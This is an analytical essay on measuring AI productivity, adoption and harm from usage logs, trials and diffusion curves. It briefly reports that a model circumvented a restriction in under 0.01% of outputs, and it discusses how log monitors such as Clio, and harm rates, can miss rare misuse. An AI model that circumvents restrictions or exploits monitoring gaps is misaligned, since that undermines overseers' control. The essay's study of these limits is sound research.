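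Workers offered Copilot spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email. The estimated saving for people who used it in at least half the weeks was 3.6 hours, or 31% of the 11.7 hours the average worker had spent on email beforehand. These figures imply that the offer raised the share of regular users by about 36 percentage points (1.3 ÷ 3.6 = 0.36).

The 3.6-hour figure comes from dividing the same 1.3 hours among fewer people, so it is not evidence that regular users gain nearly three times as much as everyone else. The calculation assumes that occasional users saved nothing. If the 36% of workers who were regular users saved two and a half hours each, and another 54% saved 45 minutes each, the average effect of the offer would still be 1.3 hours, but the 3.6-hour figure would overstate regular users' savings by more than an hour.

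Counting anyone who ever tried the tool as a user has the opposite problem, because it averages the saving over people who barely used it. More than 90% of workers would count as users, so the effect per user would be only slightly above 1.3 hours. All of these figures come from one trial with one log.

The email saving may also be partly an effect of how Microsoft measures time. If someone reads an email and opens another within 15 minutes, its software counts both, and the gap between them, as one session. Copilot users grouped their email into fewer blocks, so their sessions may have contained fewer of these gaps. Some of the measured saving might therefore be time they had never spent on email. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion paper, found that workers with Copilot replied to as many conversations as their colleagues, and somewhat sooner, so they are unlikely to have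 saved time by ignoring messages.

There is less evidence of wider benefits. Regular users seem to have finished documents 5% to 25% faster, but they didn't write significantly more of them or spend less time in meetings. The trial didn't directly measure what the workers achieved. Dillon and colleagues also cite a Danish study that found no measurable effect of chatbots on earnings or working hours. This fits the surveys in which people reported gains for themselves more often than for their organisations.

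### AI scribes in the clinic

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. Hospitals already log how often doctors use a scribe and how long they spend on each note, so scribes suit this kind of trial. Paul Lukac and colleagues at UCLA Health published such a trial in 2025, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*. They randomly assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a rival scribe called Nabla, or no scribe for two months.

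| | Share of visits with the scribe | Change in time per note, compared with no scribe |
|---|---|---|
| DAX Copilot | 33.5% | −1.7% (−9.4% to +5.9%) |
| Nabla | 29.5% | −9.5% (−17.2% to −1.8%) |

Doctors used DAX slightly more than Nabla, but only Nabla produced a statistically significant saving. The intervals overlap a good deal, so the trial doesn't establish that Nabla is better, but it shows that a hospital couldn't safely choose between the two based on which one its doctors used more.

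Even doctors given Nabla used it in only 29.5% of visits. If the whole 9.5% saving came from those visits, and their notes would otherwise have taken the usual time, the scribe cut the time on those notes by about 32% (9.5 ÷ 0.295). The second assumption is doubtful, because doctors may have used the scribe mainly for long consultations, or for simple ones where they trusted it to be accurate. The comparison between the two scribes can't show whether doctors who used a scribe more often also saved more time per note.

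Errors in EHR time logs matter less in these trials than in the studies that compared logs with observers, because random assignment gives each group roughly the same errors. But a scribe can change the errors in its own group by replacing typing with quiet reading. Logs with a short inactivity cut-off leave out that reading, so the scribe could appear to save more time than it did.

### From a conversation to the whole economy

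Trials are slow and expensive, while AI companies have millions of conversations to hand. In Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory tried to calculate the effect on the US economy from 100,000 of them. The calculation has five steps:

1. Sample conversations from Claude.ai, using a method that protects users' privacy.
2. Have Claude estimate how long each task would have taken a person without AI, and how long it took with Claude.
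3. Match each task to an entry in the US government's catalogue of the tasks that make up each occupation.
4. Weight the time saved on each task by the share of US wages that pays for it.
5. Add up the savings and spread them over ten years.

By Claude's estimates, the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and using Claude cut the time for individual tasks by about 80%, which would reduce a 90-minute task to about 18 minutes.

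In a simplified example of the fourth step, an occupation earns 2% of all wages and spends a tenth of its time writing reports, so those reports account for 0.2% of the national wage bill. If Claude cuts the time they take by 80%, it saves work worth 0.16% of all wages. Tamkin and McCrory added up such savings across the economy and estimated an increase in labour productivity growth of 1.8 percentage points a year, which would compound to about 20% over a decade.

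They don't present this estimate as a forecast. It assumes that businesses throughout the economy adopt 2025-level AI over ten years, and leaves out the actual pace of adoption and any improvement in the models. They also stress that a conversation doesn't include the time people spend on the task afterwards, such as checking Claude's answer. If, for example, someone spends 18 minutes with Claude on a 90-minute task and another 30 minutes correcting the result, the saving falls from 80% to 47%.

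The first estimate treated every attempted task as a success, while a later version allows for tasks on which Claude fails. Gend's *ChatGPT, Claude and Productivity*, a consultancy's summary, reports that this change cut the estimate from 1.8 percentage points a year to about 1.0, or roughly 10% over the decade.

The sample is also uneven. Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, found more than 3,000 different work tasks on Claude.ai, but the ten most common made up 24% of conversations, and most of this concentrated use was related to coding. Estimates for many other tasks must be based on far fewer conversations, which come from people who chose to try AI for those tasks. Someone who knows that Claude is bad at a task won't use it for that task, so the log contains mostly cases where Claude helps.

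### What happened when METR tried it on its own staff

Nobody timed the work in Anthropic's study, either with or without AI. METR (2026) examined more closely how reliable such estimates are by applying a similar method to its own technical staff, whom it could also question. It collected 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven staff members had produced in January 2026. One AI model summarised the longer transcripts, and another estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the work that succeeded. METR measured the time people actually spent by counting every ten-minute window in which they typed at least one message.

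By this measure, AI made the seven people between 1.5 and 13 times as fast on these tasks. METR describes the figures as a soft upper limit and believes the real gain was substantially lower.

One reason is that AI changes which jobs people do. Suppose an engineer spends an hour getting Claude to build a charting tool that would have taken ten hours by hand. Without Claude, the engineer wouldn't have spent more than two hours on it. The log-based estimate is a tenfold gain, but the tool is worth only about twice the time spent on it. This seems to be common. When METR staff reviewed eight pull requests, they judged that three and a half of them were work the person wouldn't have done without AI. Those accounted for about 47% of the time all eight were estimated to take without AI. Anthropic had earlier estimated the share of such work at 27%, based on a survey of its own staff.

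People also do a lot of work without AI. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with Claude at four times the usual speed and four hours in meetings. The coding would take 16 hours without AI and the meetings would still take four, so the researcher does 20 hours' worth of work in an eight-hour day, which is 2.5 times the usual amount rather than four.

The model that judged the transcripts was better at ranking tasks by duration than at estimating how long each would take. METR compared its estimates with 34 human estimates and found a correlation of 0.83 on a logarithmic scale, but the model's estimates were typically off by a factor of two or three, and usually too high. When several staff members estimated their own speed-up, every answer was below the model's central estimate for that person. Their answers could also be wrong, but developers in METR's first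 trial overestimated how much AI helped them. If the staff did the same, the model overestimated their speed-up by even more than this comparison shows.

The ten-minute windows could add to the exaggeration. Someone who sends one message and then spends half an hour just reading the resulting code is counted as working for ten minutes.

The heaviest user had the largest measured gain, and ran an average of at least 2.3 main agents at a time, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.5. Running several agents at once may well make someone faster, but it also makes it easier to start jobs that aren't worth much, and METR couldn't tell from the transcripts how much of the difference was real. In a later report on a survey of AI use, METR (2026) describes evidence from broad deployment as plentiful and fairly cheap, but often hard to reason about because of who chooses to use AI and for what.

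### Most of the code, but how much of the progress?

Software companies report a simpler statistic, the share of their code that AI writes. At Google it rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% in autumn 2025 and then to 75%, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) gives a similar figure for its AI lab, Google DeepMind, and also assesses whether AI was speeding up the lab's research. The assessment found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but people remained involved.

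The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that AI writes more than 75% of Google DeepMind's production code. It also reports that the share of code changes with about 75% AI involvement rose from 44% to 91% between April and September 2026, but that around 88% of changes still needed a person to guide the AI repeatedly or contribute to the work. The news site Decrypt reported that the lab's internal index of model capability had continued to rise at a steady rate.

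These findings are compatible because writing code is only part of developing a model. If coding takes up 20 days of a 100-day project and AI makes it five times as fast, the project takes 84 days, a speed-up of 19%. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the project would still take 80 days, which might be spent waiting for training runs to finish, deciding what to try next and working out why something failed.

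In an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help people build their successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. His emphasis differs from the safety report's, perhaps partly because the two were describing different things. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, and AI could help a lab finish and release models sooner without making each one a bigger advance. The lab may also have changed its view in a month, though that is a short time for much new evidence to appear. A safety report and an interview also have different purposes. I'd give the report more weight because it was meant to measure the effect, but neither account is independent.

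METR's outside assessment of Anthropic found more acceleration, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively credited AI with around 80% of the acceleration. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the analysts treated the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when they included other labs' models.

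Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. Still, METR's doubling is far below the growth in code output reported in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which says the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because METR's baseline is March 2024 to October 2025, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But taking eight times the code to mean eight times the progress would still be a large overestimate.

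Reviewing and repairing the extra code may account for some of the missing benefit. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes logs covering 22,000 developers, collected by Faros AI, a company that measures software teams. By May 2026 individual developers were still getting more done with AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than those gains. As with Shopify's "slop grenades", the extra work falls on colleagues and doesn't show up in one person's log.

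### Filler pushes the two methods in opposite directions

None of the trials above set a usage quota, and people with their own Claude accounts have no quota to fill either, so quota-filling use probably had little effect on any of these estimates. A company that applied the same methods to its own staff under a usage mandate would underestimate what AI does for each real user if it ran a trial, and overestimate the total time saved if it calculated from its logs.

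Take the trial first. A firm offers an assistant to a random half of its staff and sets them a target. Their average output ends up 2% higher than that of the other half, and the share of logged users is 40 points higher. The effect per logged user appears to be

2% ÷ 0.40 = 5%.

Now suppose that only 69% of those additional users do any real work with the assistant. The rest send filler, which neither helps nor harms their output. The offer has then raised the share of real users by only 27.6 points, and the effect per real user is

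2% ÷ 0.276 = 7.2%.

The 69% comes from the Chinese medical-device company, where 31% of queries were repeated or off-task. That was a share of queries, not of people, so this calculation is an illustration, not an estimate for any firm. It also assumes that the offer affects output only through real use. If filler wastes working time, the gap widens. For example, if each person who sends only filler loses 1% of their output, real users must gain about 7.7% for the average gain to be 2%.

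The 2% figure is correct whatever the log contains. It measures how much offering the tool with a target changed output, which is what most employers want to know. It would be wrong only if people could also inflate the output measure, as they could with pull requests.

For the second method, suppose a firm logs 200,000 queries in a month and multiplies them by five minutes saved per query:

200,000 × 5 minutes = 16,667 hours.

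If 31% of the queries are filler that save nothing and take a minute each to send, those 62,000 queries waste 1,033 hours and the other 138,000 save 11,500 hours. The net saving is 10,467 hours, so the firm's estimate is 59% too high. This is also an illustration, and it assumes that every work query saves five minutes after subtracting checking time and that the classifier sorted the queries correctly.

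| | All logged use counted as work | 31% counted as filler |
|---|---|---|
| Trial: effect per user | 5% | 7.2% |
| Log: hours saved in a month | 16,667 | 10,467 |

The log-based method can get the direction of a change wrong. If the firm relaxes its target and filler falls by half, the log will contain 169,000 queries and the estimated saving will drop by 2,583 hours, but the true saving will rise by 517 hours because people waste less time. Something like this may have happened at the Chinese company, where sales rose by about 7% after branches moved to a lower target, although the cause is uncertain.

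Having a model read the conversations wouldn't solve this. METR instructed its model judge to give no credit for casual chat, but to treat a task as successful if the user moved on to a new topic without complaining. People who don't want the output have no reason to complain. Suppose an engineer spends ten minutes on an unwanted prototype, like those the Microsoft engineer admitted to making. If the judge estimates that it would have taken five hours by hand, the engineer will appear to have worked 30 times as fast. This kind of filler can add hours of imaginary savings to an estimate, compared with the imaginary five minutes that a repeated query adds to a firm's estimate.

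## Forecasts of diffusion from usage data

New technologies usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again once most of the people who want them have them. Plotted over time, the share of adopters forms an S-shaped curve. Forecasters fit this curve to the early figures and extend it to estimate later ones. This works only if people keep adopting for the same reasons as the early adopters, and a rule requiring people to use the technology can change those reasons abruptly.

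The simplest S-curve is the logistic curve. If F is the share that has adopted, its log-odds,

ln(F ÷ (1 − F)),

rise by the same amount every month. If everyone adopts eventually, two points are enough to fix the whole curve.

In 1969 the marketing scholar Frank Bass proposed a version that separates two reasons for adopting. In each period,

new adopters = (p + qF)(1 − F).

The last term is the share that hasn't adopted yet. Each of these people has a chance p of adopting because of outside influence, such as advertising, and an additional chance qF of copying people who already have. Suppose p is 0.02 and q is 0.4 a year. In the first year 2% adopt. Once half have adopted, another 11% follow within a year, because (0.02 + 0.2) × 0.5 = 0.11. At 90%, only 3.8% adopt in a year because few people are left. The slow start and steep middle come from q, since adoption would be fastest at the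 beginning if q were zero.

### When payment looks like imitation

A mandate or subsidy is an outside influence, so it raises p, but only while it lasts. Forecasters usually treat p and q as constants, so they can fit a sudden acceleration only by choosing a larger q, and they mistake the effect of the mandate or subsidy for imitation.

Suppose a hypothetical country has 1,000 hospitals that ignore one another's decisions about buying an EHR, so q is zero. Each year, 3% of the hospitals without an EHR buy one. After three years, the government starts paying for EHRs, and the rate jumps to 30%.

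| Year | Share of remaining hospitals that adopt | Hospitals with an EHR at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 30 |
| 2 | 3% | 59 |
| 3 | 3% | 87 |
| 4 | 30% | 361 |
| 5 | 30% | 553 |
| 6 | 30% | 687 |
| 7 | 30% | 781 |
| 8 | 30% | 847 |

The last column roughly follows an S-curve. In the Bass model, the middle column should equal p + qF, a straight line, where F is the share of hospitals that already had an EHR when the year began. Fitting that line to the eight rates gives p = 0.09 and q = 0.33. An analyst would conclude from the positive q that hospitals were copying one another, although none of them were. If the payments stopped after year 8, the fitted model would predict 57 new adopters the next year, but the true number would be about five.

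Liang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Adoption of Electronic Health Records (EHRs) in China*, fitted the Bass model to yearly hospital adoption rates in China and the United States. For US hospitals from 2008 to 2017 they got p = 0.02 and q = 0.58, and for Chinese hospitals p = 0.10 and q = 0.11. They described the American curve as more typical of a market and the Chinese one as more typical of government policy. But the US government was paying hospitals to use EHRs for most of that period, and they call the law behind those payments a major driving force. The low p probably reflects the slow years before the payments began. American hospitals may well have copied one another too, but we can't tell how much from the shape of the curve.

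Forecasters also can't account for a programme that doesn't exist yet. The blog post *JAMIA reports it will be 2024* (2006) describes a forecast in a medical informatics journal that EHR adoption in small practices would reach its maximum in 2024 "under current conditions". Three years later, Congress created a programme that changed those conditions.

### How much the payments sped up EHRs

The share of US hospitals with at least a basic EHR rose from 9.4% in 2008 to 83.8% in 2015. The 2008 figure understates how computerised hospitals were, because a "basic" EHR had to have all ten functions on a list, including doctors' notes and electronic medication orders, in at least one clinical unit. In *Reconsidering hospital EHR adoption at the dawn of HITECH*, Everson, Rubin and Friedman (2020) found from the 2008 survey that the median hospital already had six of the ten. In a separate survey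 that year, 73% of hospitals reported having at least part of an EHR.

Another 12% of hospitals had nine functions and counted as non-adopters. If each had added the missing function, the adoption rate would have more than doubled, from 9% to 21%, while the average number of functions rose only from 5.8 to 5.9. An all-or-nothing definition can therefore produce a steep adoption curve even when hospitals add functions gradually.

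Two studies estimated how much of the rise the payments caused. Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha compared hospitals that were eligible for the payments with hospitals that weren't. In eligible hospitals, annual growth in adoption rose from 3.2 percentage points to 14.2, according to the University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017). In ineligible hospitals, it rose from 0.1 points to 3.3. The increase was 7.8 points a year larger in eligible hospitals, which would add up to 39 points over the five years from 2011 to 2015, or roughly half the total rise.

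The ineligible hospitals may be a poor guide to what the eligible ones would have done without the payments. The programme paid short-stay acute care hospitals, while the ineligible ones were of other kinds and were barely adopting EHRs even before the payments.

*Investment Subsidies and the Adoption of Electronic Medical Records in Hospitals* (Dranove, Garthwaite and colleagues, 2014) avoided this problem by comparing eligible hospitals with one another. The payments depended partly on how many Medicare and Medicaid patients a hospital treated, so some hospitals stood to gain much more than others relative to their costs. Among independent hospitals, adoption of advanced systems rose from 48% in 2008 to 77% in 2011. The researchers estimated that it would have reached 67% without the payments, so the programme caused about a third of the rise. They estimated that adoption would have reached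 77% by 2013 anyway.

The effect is smaller partly because the data stop in the first year of payments. The method would also miss anything that pushed all hospitals equally toward adoption, such as a general belief that paper records were obsolete. The measure of adoption was also generous, counting a hospital from the year it signed a contract for either electronic ordering or electronic doctors' notes, even if nobody had used the software yet.

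The evidence is much weaker for office doctors. *Impact of the HITECH Act on physicians' adoption of electronic health records* used Bass curves to estimate adoption without the payments. Actual adoption of any EHR was about 7% higher, Healthcare Dive reports, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and it shrank or became negative under other versions of the model. The study found no substantial effect for basic systems. Palmer (2015), in *What has been the preliminary impact of federal programs*, applied several methods to surveys of doctors and hospitals in Texas, and they didn't consistently show a large effect either.

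Doctors and hospitals might differ for good reasons. Everson and colleagues report that participating hospitals received $3.3 million on average and participating doctors $31,000. Over the life of the programme, 98% of eligible hospitals took part, compared with 60% of eligible office-based providers.

The definition of an EHR matters here too. "Any EHR" covered whatever system a doctor reported using, however limited. A doctor who replaced an old system with a certified one to earn the payments had an EHR before and after, so the switch added nothing to the count. The stricter "basic" definition included functions such as clinical notes, prescription orders and viewing laboratory results (Blavin and Buntin 2013). But the series for basic systems began only in 2006, which left three years of data before Congress passed the law, too few to establish the trajectory of adoption.

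The larger problem is that the doctors' study had no comparison group of doctors who were ineligible for the programme's payments. Its estimate therefore depends on the curve being right, and a curve with a large q already predicts rapid growth, which leaves little growth to attribute to the payments. The study attributed most adoption to "imitation" effects, in which doctors copy their peers "or respond to mandates". In Bass's terms a mandate is an outside influence, so it belongs in p. If q includes responses to mandates, a large q is not evidence that doctors would have adopted the software without a mandate.

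The hospital studies are more convincing because both had a comparison group. They suggest that paying for use can speed up adoption considerably, though Dranove and colleagues' result suggests that many hospitals would have bought the software a couple of years later anyway. Forecasts need to account for this, because purchases that a programme brings forward won't be made later.

### A forecast that missed by 36 points

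The Chinese medical-device company offers a simple test of extrapolation. By the end of March 2025, before the quota, 14.8% of staff had tried the AI assistant. By the end of April, after a month of the quota, 46% had. The log-odds at those two dates were

ln(0.148 ÷ 0.852) = −1.75 and ln(0.46 ÷ 0.54) = −0.16,

a rise of 1.59 in a month. Two more months at that pace would bring them to −0.16 + 2 × 1.59 = 3.02, and

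F = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−3.02) = 0.953.

A logistic forecast made at the end of April would therefore have put the share of staff who had sent at least one query at about 95% by the end of June. Gong and colleagues report that the actual share was 59.1%. With about 5,000 staff, the forecast would have overestimated the number of users by about 1,800.

| End of month, 2025 | Logistic forecast | Actual share who had ever used it | Share of remaining staff who started that month |
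|---|---|---|---|
| March | (used for the fit) | 14.8% | 14.8% |
| April | (used for the fit) | 46.0% | 36.6% |
| May | 80.7% | 55.1% | 16.9% |
| June | 95.3% | 59.1% | 8.9% |

The final column shows why the forecast failed. If people had mainly been copying colleagues, the rate at which those who hadn't started began using AI should have kept rising as users became more common. Instead, it more than doubled when the quota was introduced, then fell by about half each month. The threat of a fine quickly persuaded the people it could, and those who remained were harder to persuade. A logistic curve can't reproduce this pattern because its rate rises with the number of users.

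The forecaster could not have spotted the error from the April data, because a logistic curve passes exactly through any two rising points. The mistake was fitting the curve to one point from before the mandate and one from after. A curve through the April and May figures, both from after the mandate, predicts 64% for June, which is off by about five points instead of 36. But the same curve predicts 94% by the end of December, when the actual figure was 72.7%. The assumption that everyone would eventually use the assistant was therefore also wrong, or at least would take much longer to come true than the curve predicts.

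Even an accurate forecast of this series wouldn't have predicted use, because the share of people who have ever tried something can't fall unless the company's staff changes. If every April beginner had sent one query and given up, the figure for the end of April would still have been 46%. A forecast of the number of queries would instead have been too high in July, when branches began lowering the target and their counts dropped.

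### Anthropic's index

Companies that make AI products publish their own measures of how far AI has spread, mostly based on people who use it without an employer's quota. Anthropic's Economic Index doesn't try to measure the share of people who use AI. Its geographical measure is

usage index = a place's share of Claude use ÷ its share of the working-age population.

Anthropic's usage index divides a place's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population, so a US state with 2% of the country's working-age people and 3% of its Claude use scores 1.5. When Anthropic introduced the index in September 2025, Singapore scored 4.6 and India 0.27. The index compares places well enough, but it doesn't measure overall adoption, because every state could score exactly 1 whether 5% or 90% of Americans used Claude.

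In its January 2026 report, Anthropic forecast that use per person would even out across US states in two to five years. In March, with three more months of data, it changed the forecast to five to nine years (Anthropic, 2026). The estimate assumes that every state is moving towards an index of 1 and that the gaps close in proportion to their size, so a small change in speed moves the date a long way. If the gaps shrink by 15% a quarter, for example, 90% of the difference disappears in three and a half years, but at 8% a quarter it takes almost seven. Use per person was not converging between countries, so there was no similar trend to project. The 20 countries with the highest use per person increased their share of population-adjusted use from 45% to 48%.

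Mandates probably contributed little to the revision. A quota at one company could raise a small state's figure, but most Claude.ai conversations aren't for work. In the March report, 42% were personal and 12% were coursework.

A shift between products is a more likely source of error. The same report describes coding moving from Claude.ai to Claude Code and other software that connects to Claude directly. If programmers in high-use states moved first, those states' Claude.ai figures would fall and usage across states would appear to converge, even if everyone was using Claude as much as before.

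### Microsoft's population shares

Microsoft estimates the share of people who use AI from anonymised records from Windows computers, which it adjusts for how many people have a device and for use on phones (Misra, Wang and colleagues, *Measuring AI Diffusion*, 2025). The records come from more than a billion devices, according to Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026). Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) reports that the share of the world's working-age population using AI rose from 16.3% to 17.8% in the first quarter of 2026. The share was 31.3% in the United States and 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates, the highest of any country.

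The adjustments greatly affect the estimates. In a simplified version with invented numbers, 30% of a country's Windows users open an AI website, half of working-age people use a computer, and the analyst multiplies by 1.4 to account for people who use AI only on their phones. The estimate is 0.30 × 0.50 × 1.4 = 21%. The worldwide rise from 16.3% to 17.8% is a 9% increase, so raising the phone multiplier by 9% would produce the same growth with no new users.

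The US figure is probably too low. In the survey by Bick and colleagues, 45% of employed adults said in spring 2026 that they used generative AI for their job. If about three-quarters of working-age Americans are employed, these workers make up about a third of the working-age population, without counting anyone who uses AI only at home.

These figures record past use, so forecasting from them requires choosing a curve. If the worldwide share keeps rising by 1.5 percentage points a quarter, it will reach 50% in the summer of 2031. A logistic curve through the same two figures reaches 50% in late 2029. Two figures a quarter apart aren't enough to determine which curve is right.

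Padding has little effect on this series because it counts people, not queries. Someone who sends 140 filler queries counts as one user, and would probably have been counted anyway. The estimate also covers only selected AI websites and apps. It leaves out AI features inside productivity tools and enterprise systems (Our World in Data, *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools*, 2026), where many employers set their targets. A mandate can raise the figure only by adding people who would otherwise not have used any of those websites or apps. Even if 5% of working-age Americans had a quota and a third of them used AI only to meet it, the US figure would be less than two percentage points too high. Both shares are guesses, and probably too high.

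### OpenAI and the limits of the objection

OpenAI's best-known usage study, *How People Use ChatGPT* by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues (2025), is even less exposed to inflation by quotas because it covered consumer accounts and left out the business plans that employers buy. It compared weekly active accounts with the adult population and estimated that about 10% of the world's adults were using ChatGPT by July 2025, though people with two accounts could count twice. More than 70% of messages were unrelated to work, and people face no penalty for not using ChatGPT for personal tasks. These figures are now well over a year old, but there is no reason to think that quotas inflated them.

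The argument about employer mandates has little force for consumer use. Consumer data still have the usual problems, such as counting a single visit as use and relying on guesses about phone use, but employer targets don't cause these problems. Fast consumer growth is also not a reliable forecast for workplaces, where people use different products for different reasons.

The objection is likely to matter more as these series change. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use Claude, because more of the activity now consists of long tasks carried out by agents. It has begun sampling conversations continuously, and found that personal use made up around 35% of chat and Cowork (its agent for office tasks) on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends, with a lower share in Claude Code. Companies have also set spending minimums and built token leaderboards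 for coding agents, so a diffusion series that follows users from chat to agents will include more of the activity that employers reward.

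## Monitoring deployed AI through logged interactions

AI developers also search their logs for harm, because tests before release cover only the problems the testers thought of. They look through real conversations for misuse, errors, new kinds of use and unreported incidents. Deployers (the companies and public bodies that put an AI system to use) can do the same with whatever records they hold. This monitoring requires the text of the conversations, or at least a summary of it, because a message count doesn't distinguish a request for help writing a scam from a request for a recipe.

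### How Clio summarises conversations

Reading millions of private conversations would be slow and intrusive. Anthropic built Clio so that an AI model does the reading and analysts see only summaries of groups of conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A model notes a few facts about each conversation, such as its topic and language, leaving out private details.
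2. The software groups conversations whose topics are similar in meaning, even if the wording differs.
3. A model writes a title and a short summary for each group.
4. The software arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so that an analyst can start from a broad heading and work down to narrow ones.

Clio discards groups with too few conversations or accounts, and another model removes any summary that still contains private information. When the researchers ran Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, it assigned 94% to the right category, though real conversations are probably messier. In an audit covering 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the summaries that remained after filtering. However, *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how private information can still leak from summaries of this kind.

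Anthropic relaxes some of these protections when it looks for misuse. It keeps the small groups, skips the final privacy check and can trace results to individual accounts, although only a few authorised staff may see them. One search found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts were an automated network producing spam, and Anthropic banned them.

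Clio also helps find errors in Anthropic's other safeguards, including classifiers, which are models that flag harmful conversations. Tamkin and colleagues had a separate model score how concerning conversations were, then looked for groups of conversations where the scores and the flags disagreed. The classifiers had been flagging harmless requests for help with CVs and for statistics for Dungeons & Dragons monsters.

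Developers can also use logged interactions to monitor new uses. In October 2024, Anthropic released a feature that lets Claude operate a computer. Soon afterwards, it ran Clio on conversations involving the feature to look for problems it hadn't predicted. More recently, it analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people, partly to learn whether people without coding experience can direct an agent through technical work.

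Like other log analyses, Clio can't show why people asked a question or what they did with the answer. It finds patterns across many conversations and may miss a single very serious case. If an ordinary run discards groups of fewer than 50, for instance, 40 conversations about the same fraud wouldn't appear in the results. Tamkin and colleagues also warn that Clio can't prove a kind of misuse is absent.

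### Conversations outside the log

The published Clio results cover only free and Pro accounts on Claude.ai. They leave out Team and Enterprise customers and everyone who uses Claude through its API. Employers set their targets mostly on the kinds of accounts left out, so the results provide little evidence about companies with a mandate. Anthropic's safety searches do include some API traffic, but they exclude certain customers whose contracts prevent Anthropic from retaining their data.

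Employers' and developers' logs miss different interactions. When someone uses a personal account for work, the employer's logs miss the conversation, but the developer may have all of it. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, which leaves the developer with no record. If the Chinese medical-device company ran its adapted DeepSeek models on its own servers, DeepSeek would have received none of the queries that Gong and colleagues analysed.

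A low rate of misuse in one developer's logs therefore applies only to the customers it monitors. Other customers could be safer or riskier. For example, a hospital might insist that the developer keep none of its data because patient records are sensitive, and it might use AI more carefully than most customers but with more serious consequences.

### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act requires logging and monitoring for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. Its duties fall on both providers and deployers. Providers develop a system, or have it developed, and put it on the market.

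| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Providers | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Providers | Keep the logs they control, normally for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployers | Monitor the system in line with the provider's instructions, report serious incidents, and keep the logs they control, normally for at least six months |
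| 72 | Providers | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its lifetime, following a written plan |

Most of these duties don't apply yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for stand-alone systems under the part of the Act containing Articles 12, 19 and 26. For systems built into products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the law firm VdA.

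Article 72 is in a different chapter, so its original date of 2 August 2026 appears unchanged. It probably has little effect so far, because the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are among those the EU postponed. Most ordinary office use of a chatbot, such as drafting emails, will fall outside all four articles.

A provider could comply with Articles 12 and 19 by keeping logs that nobody reads. Articles 26 and 72 require monitoring, but a regulator can much more easily check whether a company kept logs than whether anyone read them carefully. The auditors of the meaningful-use programme, who mostly checked paperwork, had the same difficulty.

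### A lower rate with the same harm

Monitors often report harm as a rate. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the safety documentation for Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, reports that the model circumvented a restriction in under 0.01% of completions (individual outputs). Rates let readers compare a busy month with a quiet one. But people who use AI to fill a quota add harmless interactions to the total, which lowers the rate.

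Imagine a company whose staff have a million real interactions with an assistant each month, 40 of which cause harm, for example by giving a customer wrong advice. The company then introduces a quota, and filler grows to 31% of the new total, the figure from the Chinese company. The real interactions are now only 69% of the log, so the total is

1,000,000 ÷ 0.69 ≈ 1,449,000,

and the rate is

40 ÷ 1.449 = 27.6 per million.

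The monitor would report a fall of 31%, although just as many customers got wrong advice. In general,

measured rate = real rate × (1 − filler share).

The error reverses when the company relaxes its quota. If filler halves, the measured rate rises to 32.7 per million, and the assistant seems 18% more dangerous.

Filler also makes harm harder to find by sampling. Before the quota, a reviewer who read 100,000 random interactions could expect to find four harmful ones, with about a 2% chance of finding none. With the filler, the reviewer could expect to find 2.8, with about a 6% chance of finding none. Filler could cause false alarms as well. If 50 colleagues paste the same list of questions to meet their targets, the log will contain near-identical requests from many accounts, like the spam network that Clio found.

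This example assumes that filler is harmless, which is reasonable for a chatbot answering a pointless question. The assumption is less safe for agents, because an agent run only to use up tokens can still delete a file.

A mandate may also increase harm. Employees short of their target may give the assistant work it does badly, such as quoting a contract from memory. Suppose the quota adds 50,000 such interactions and they cause 20 harmful events, ten times the usual rate.

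| | Real interactions | Filler | Harmful events | Measured rate per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No quota | 1,000,000 | 0 | 40 | 40.0 |
| Quota adds filler | 1,000,000 | 449,000 | 40 | 27.6 |
| Quota adds filler and unsuitable tasks | 1,050,000 | 472,000 | 60 | 39.4 |

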